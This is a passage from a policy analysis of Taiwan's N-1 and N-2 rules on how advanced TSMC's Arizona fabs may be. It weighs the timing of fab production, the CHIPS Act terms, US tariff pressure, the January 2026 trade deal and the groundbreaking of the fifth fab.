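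If A16 counts as part of N2, TSMC must wait for A14 in the second half of 2028 before making N2 in Arizona, and the timing is tighter. The second fab was due to receive equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026 and should start production six to twelve months later, in the third quarter of 2027. If the third fab takes as long after receiving its equipment, it would start between March and September 2028. N-1 might then delay N2 by up to about nine months, or not at all. If the rule counted from A14's development, there would probably be no delay. TSMC's public target is also looser than this estimate, since "by the end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030.

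An N-2 rule would be much more disruptive. If A16 is part of N2, the rule would bar N3 from Arizona until the second half of 2028, about a year after TSMC plans to start making it there. TSMC could not make N2 there until the node after A14 arrives, perhaps in 2031.

TSMC's record also suggests that N-2 is not a long-standing rule. When Arizona began making N4 chips in late 2024, the leading node in volume production was N3, only one generation ahead. N4 fell two generations behind only when N2 production started in the fourth quarter of 2025. Lin stated the N-2 principle that December, so he may have been describing the gap that happened to exist then.

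The three-year rule that Taiwanese media reported in 2024 would avoid the argument about generations. It would allow N2 production abroad from late 2028 and A16 from around the end of 2029. N-1 would allow A16 about a year earlier.

### Lin's example

In Lin's example, TSMC could take its 1.6nm process (A16) abroad once it had developed 1.4nm (A14) or 1.2nm (A12) in Taiwan. If A16 counts as a separate generation, those two conditions imply different rules. Waiting for A14, one generation later, fits N-1, while waiting for A12, two generations later, fits N-2.

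Because Lin said "or", the arrival of either A14 or A12 would be enough. A14 comes first, so in practice his example sets a gap of one generation. If A16 is part of N2, A14 and A12 both fit N-1, because they belong to the same family.

Lin counted from development, so in his example TSMC could export A16 in the second half of 2027 if risk production is enough to show that it has developed A14. N-1 counted from volume production would not allow this until the second half of 2028, so Lin's example of the stricter rule is looser than the ordinary rule.

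### Does the rule delay anything?

N3 is the best test so far of whether the N-1 rule is what delays production in Arizona. The rule has allowed TSMC to make N3 chips there since N2 entered volume production in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, but TSMC won't do so until the third quarter of 2027. Something other than the rule must account for the seven-quarter gap.

Much of the timing depends on ordinary factory work. TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025. GeekRadar explains that TSMC then has to install the equipment and adjust the line until it produces usable chips consistently, and customers have to qualify their designs on it. When Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, postponed production at the first fab in July 2023, he blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment.

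TSMC also has good reasons to start new processes in Taiwan. Its main research centre is in Hsinchu, where the people who developed a process can help production engineers fix its early faults. N2 is now ramping up in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Overseas production also costs more, and TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. The first Arizona fab's yields, the share of its chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. This shows that Arizona can run an established process well, but N4 was already mature when it arrived, so it doesn't show whether Arizona could start a new one.

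TSMC's executives attribute the schedule to lead times and demand. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". He said the timing of the new Arizona capacity would depend on the market. In *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026), Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, attributed the expansion to customer demand and strong government support.

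The counter-argument is that Taiwan's policy shaped these plans from the beginning. TSMC already knew the one-generation rule from its business in China, so it may have built the gap into its plans to avoid proposing something officials might reject. Its 2022 plan for Arizona is consistent with this, since it put N4 there in 2024 and 3nm in 2026, each a generation behind Taiwan.

That argument is stronger for the choice of process than for the timing. Without the policy, TSMC might have planned 2nm for the second fab. Yet it is also adding two 3nm fabs for 2027 and 2028 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, where no export rule applies. Demand for 3nm chips is therefore enough to explain why TSMC would want another 3nm fab in Arizona. Requests from customers can also explain why TSMC brought the second fab's date forward in 2026, which the policy can't easily do.

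A14 will be a harder test of the rule. If A16 counts as part of N2, N-1 would keep A14 out of Arizona until the next full node starts in Taiwan, perhaps around 2031. The fifth fab would open at about that time if TSMC built it as slowly as the second. If TSMC builds it faster and wants to use it for A14, the rule could delay A14 production there.

### Which AI chips Arizona can make

N4 is enough for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. AMD has also validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors there. N3 would allow Arizona to make Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of processors.

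AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC processors on N2 in Arizona but has given no date. It expects to use A14 there for later products. A16 suits large AI chips that draw a lot of power. Nvidia's Feynman processors, due in the second half of 2028, will probably use it, according to 快科技's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026). N-1 would not allow A16 in Arizona before then, so the first Feynman chips will almost certainly come from Taiwan.

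After the silicon is made, most AI processors still need to have several pieces of it combined with high-bandwidth memory in one package. TSMC only began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging fab in 2026. Until a plant that can do this work opens in the United States, chips made in Arizona will generally have to be packaged in Asia.

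## How the United States has responded

American officials have pressed Taiwan hard to move chipmaking to the United States, but none appears to have objected publicly to the N-1 or N-2 rule. Their demands are about money, the number of fabs and the share of chips made in America. TSMC can meet most of these while keeping Arizona a generation behind Taiwan.

### No known objection to the rule itself

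The Commerce Department has had several good occasions to complain about the N-1 rule. In late April 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the groundbreaking of TSMC's third Arizona fab, which is meant for N2 and A16, according to the department's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. Less than two weeks earlier, Taiwan's legislature had passed the statute that Cho wanted to use for N-1. There is no report that Lutnick raised the rule. In July 2026 the department announced TSMC's latest pledge in a release that NIST, its standards agency, also published. The release gives figures for dollars and "leading edge" facilities, but it doesn't name a process or define "leading edge".

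The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), which does the work of an embassy in Taipei, has been just as quiet. Its director, Raymond Greene, welcomed the July pledge on Facebook, but the remarks quoted in Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026) do not mention N-1. The press may have missed an objection in a congressional hearing or a US Trade Representative document, and officials may have complained in private.

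The United States has most likely been silent because the rule has not yet harmed its interests. N-1 has allowed N3 in Arizona since late 2025, well before the second fab will be ready to make it. An enforced N-2 rule would be different. When Lin described that rule, 3DTested's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* warned in the trade press that a two-generation gap could slow TSMC's American expansion.

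### The CHIPS Act award

Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip plants in the United States, President Joe Biden's administration awarded TSMC up to US$6.6 billion in 2024. TSMC was then planning to spend US$65 billion on three fabs. Under the preliminary terms, from April 2024, TSMC would use 2nm or more advanced processes in the third fab. When the Commerce Department finalised the award that November, press reports said TSMC had also agreed to use its A16 process in Arizona. The reports did not make clear whether TSMC must make A16 chips there to receive the money or had only stated a plan.

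Taiwan's three-year rule, which the press reported the same month, would also cover A16. TSMC's schedule fits both the American and Taiwanese positions, even though they sound incompatible. The company plans to open the third fab by the end of the decade, and by then either N-1 or the three-year rule would allow A16 there, though the three-year rule would leave little time to spare.

The award also gives Washington less influence than it once did. It was worth about 10 percent of the US$65 billion plan but only 2.5 percent of the current one. In December 2025 Lutnick complained about the US$6 billion given to TSMC to build US$60 billion of plants, the Taipei Times reported. Earlier that year he said of companies receiving subsidies that "we want a piece of the action", meaning shares. TSMC reportedly considered returning the money if the government asked for a stake, according to TrendForce.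 If TSMC was prepared to give up the grant, attaching a condition to it would put little pressure on the company to bring A16 to Arizona early.

### The pledges and the tariff threat

The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs than on subsidies. TSMC's plan has grown quickly under it, as the totals show.

| Announced | Planned total (US$) | What the plan covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 billion | One fab |
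| 2024 | 65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | 165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | 265 billion | About four more fabs, for 2nm and more advanced processes |

The 2020 figure comes from *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026). The research centre is a small part of the March 2025 plan, but it matters for the Taiwanese promise that TSMC's research will stay rooted in Taiwan. Wu could still truthfully say that it is if the main research remained in Hsinchu.

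In 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating semiconductor imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president impose tariffs on grounds of national security. TSMC warned the department in a letter, which the Taipei Times reported that May, that tariffs could reduce demand for chips and derail its plans for Arizona. TSMC had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the reasoning is sound, because lower demand could make it harder for TSMC to justify building the fabs that the tariffs are meant to bring to America.

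By early September 2026 the administration was still preparing a broad chip tariff. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported Lutnick as saying that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt. In December Trump again threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on foreign companies that sell in the United States without building there, according to a news brief that ran beside 找新聞's *川普宣布台積電擴大投資美國3650億美元* (2026). He said companies that invested billions in American plants could avoid the tariffs. TSMC would seem to qualify already, regardless of which process it uses in Phoenix.

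### Lutnick's call for an even split

In September 2025 Lutnick told the television channel NewsNation that Washington had discussed a new division of production with Taiwan. He recalled telling the Taiwanese that it was "vital" for them that America make half of the chips it needs, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). He argued that this was the only effective way to counter Beijing's threats to invade. The White House had also floated a "1:1" rule, under which chip companies would have to match their imports with chips made in the United States.

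Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected the idea on 1 October, after returning from tariff talks in Washington. Quartz quoted her as saying that Taiwan had "never made any commitment to a 50-50 split on chips" and would not agree to one. She also said the two sides had not discussed it in that round. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan refuses to move half of U.S.-bound chip production to American shores* reported that Taiwan wanted the talks to focus on tariffs instead. Lutnick and Cheng could both have been telling the truth if he raised the split outside the formal round.

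An even split would not by itself break N-1, because most chips that Americans buy do not use the newest process, and Arizona could in principle supply half of them from one generation behind. Lutnick's later wording is harder to reconcile with the rule. The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) reports that he spoke at the groundbreaking of the fifth fab in December 2026. He said that America had made less than 2 percent of the "cutting-edge" chips it used when Trump took office, and that the share was heading for 40 and then 50 percent. TSMC can work towards that share under N-1 if "cutting-edge" covers everything from N4 onwards, but it can contribute nothing if the term means only the leading node.

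### The January 2026 deal

Taiwan and the United States reached a trade and investment deal in January 2026. The Commerce Department's July release describes it as US$250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies, in semiconductors and other industries, plus another US$250 billion to bring the rest of the chip supply chain to America. In return, Washington cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods. *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026) notes that the first US$250 billion includes spending by TSMC, so adding the deal to TSMC's own pledges would count some of the money twice.

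Under the chip terms, as the Commerce Department summarised them in January, a Taiwanese company building fabs in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the fabs' planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. Once the fabs are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

Neither that summary nor the July release distinguishes between old and new processes, though the signed text may be more specific. If the quota works as described, a fab making 3nm chips earns TSMC the same kind of relief as one making A16. The deal therefore encourages TSMC to build more in Arizona but gives it little reason to bring its newest process there sooner. This fits N-1 very well, whether or not Taiwan's negotiators had the rule in mind.

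### Half of the world's chips

In July 2026 Trump claimed that the United States would have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term. This is a much larger target than Lutnick's, which was for the country to make half of the chips it uses.

Kung replied that however much the United States builds, it cannot reach the 16 plants that TSMC was building or planning in Taiwan, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). At the time, TSMC planned eight fabs and packaging plants in Arizona. Two weeks later it raised the total to 12, which was still below Kung's 16 but only one short of the 13 that Wei and the Cabinet spokesperson gave for Taiwan. The comparison leaves out the fabs TSMC already runs in Taiwan, which hold most of its capacity. Plant counts are also a crude measure because plants differ in size.

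TSMC's schedule is stronger evidence against Trump's claim. When his term ends in January 2029, TSMC should have two fabs running in Arizona, or three if the third opens early. Wei gave no firm timetable for the four fabs in the July pledge. Other companies also make chips in America, but they could not add enough capacity by 2029 to close a gap of that size. Focus Taiwan reported that experts had called the target impossible.

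Greene took a position much closer to Kung's than to Trump's. He argued that Taiwan would remain the anchor of the semiconductor industry as TSMC expanded abroad, and he cited the same growth in chip output that Taiwan's Cabinet cited that day. The figures show that the industry is booming, but they measure the value of its sales, which could keep rising on high prices for AI chips while Taiwan's share of the world's capacity fell.

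Greene also gave a commercial reason for the Arizona fabs, saying that TSMC could respond faster if it was closer to its largest customers. He did not ask for any particular manufacturing process. His statement is the best evidence that American diplomats, at least, think they can welcome the investment without challenging Taiwan's lead.

### Does Taiwan's lead help or endanger the United States?

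American analysts have written far more about dependence on Taiwan than about the N-1 rule, so the arguments for and against the rule must come from that wider debate.

Lutnick has argued in his remarks that the rule is a risk. If only Taiwan can make the newest chips, a Chinese blockade or invasion would immediately cut American companies off from them. N-1 ensures that these companies depend on Taiwan for as long as the rule lasts, because there is always at least one process that TSMC may not run in Arizona. The companies affected would include the designers of the most advanced AI processors.

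The silicon shield argument, by contrast, gives the United States a reason to leave some of the best chip production in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would harm the United States far more than a delay in getting the newest chips, so leaving that production there benefits the country if it deters China. But nobody knows how much chips affect Beijing's decisions. Washington may also have enough other reasons to defend Taiwan, or may decide not to defend it regardless of its chip supply.

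The United States does depend on Taiwan for chips, but the supply argument overstates the importance of the generation gap. In a blockade, a finished Arizona site under N-1 could still make chips one generation old, which most buyers could tolerate far more easily than a shortage of capacity. American technology companies still rely heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips despite TSMC's expansion, according to a New York Times report that SETN summarised on the day of the December groundbreaking. Arizona also lacks a plant to package AI processors. More fabs and a working packaging plant would improve American supply more than permission to make A16 a year or two sooner.

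### The fifth fab and A14

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, with Trump present. He claimed that the fab would make the world's first 1.4nm chips. That came closer to contradicting the N-1 rule than anything another American official has said, though he did not mention the rule. N-1 would keep A14, TSMC's 1.4nm process, out of Arizona until 2029 at the earliest.

Trump's figures that day are a reason to be cautious about his technical claims. Wei joked that every meeting with the president cost him another US$100 billion and said he was announcing that amount. Trump added it to the existing total and got US$365 billion. When Lutnick cited US$265 billion on stage, Trump corrected him. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the US$100 billion from July and that the total was still US$265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in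 Arizona factory* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that the White House stood by US$365 billion after Reuters asked about the difference and repeated it in a release the next day.

TSMC was more careful in its own announcement, giving no date for A14 and not claiming that Arizona would be first. According to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said TSMC was bringing its most advanced technologies, including A14, to the United States, and that AMD hoped to be one of the first companies to use them. TSMC can bring A14 to Arizona without breaking the N-1 rule if it waits long enough. If AMD and other customers want it there sooner, they may put more pressure on the rule than Washington has so far.
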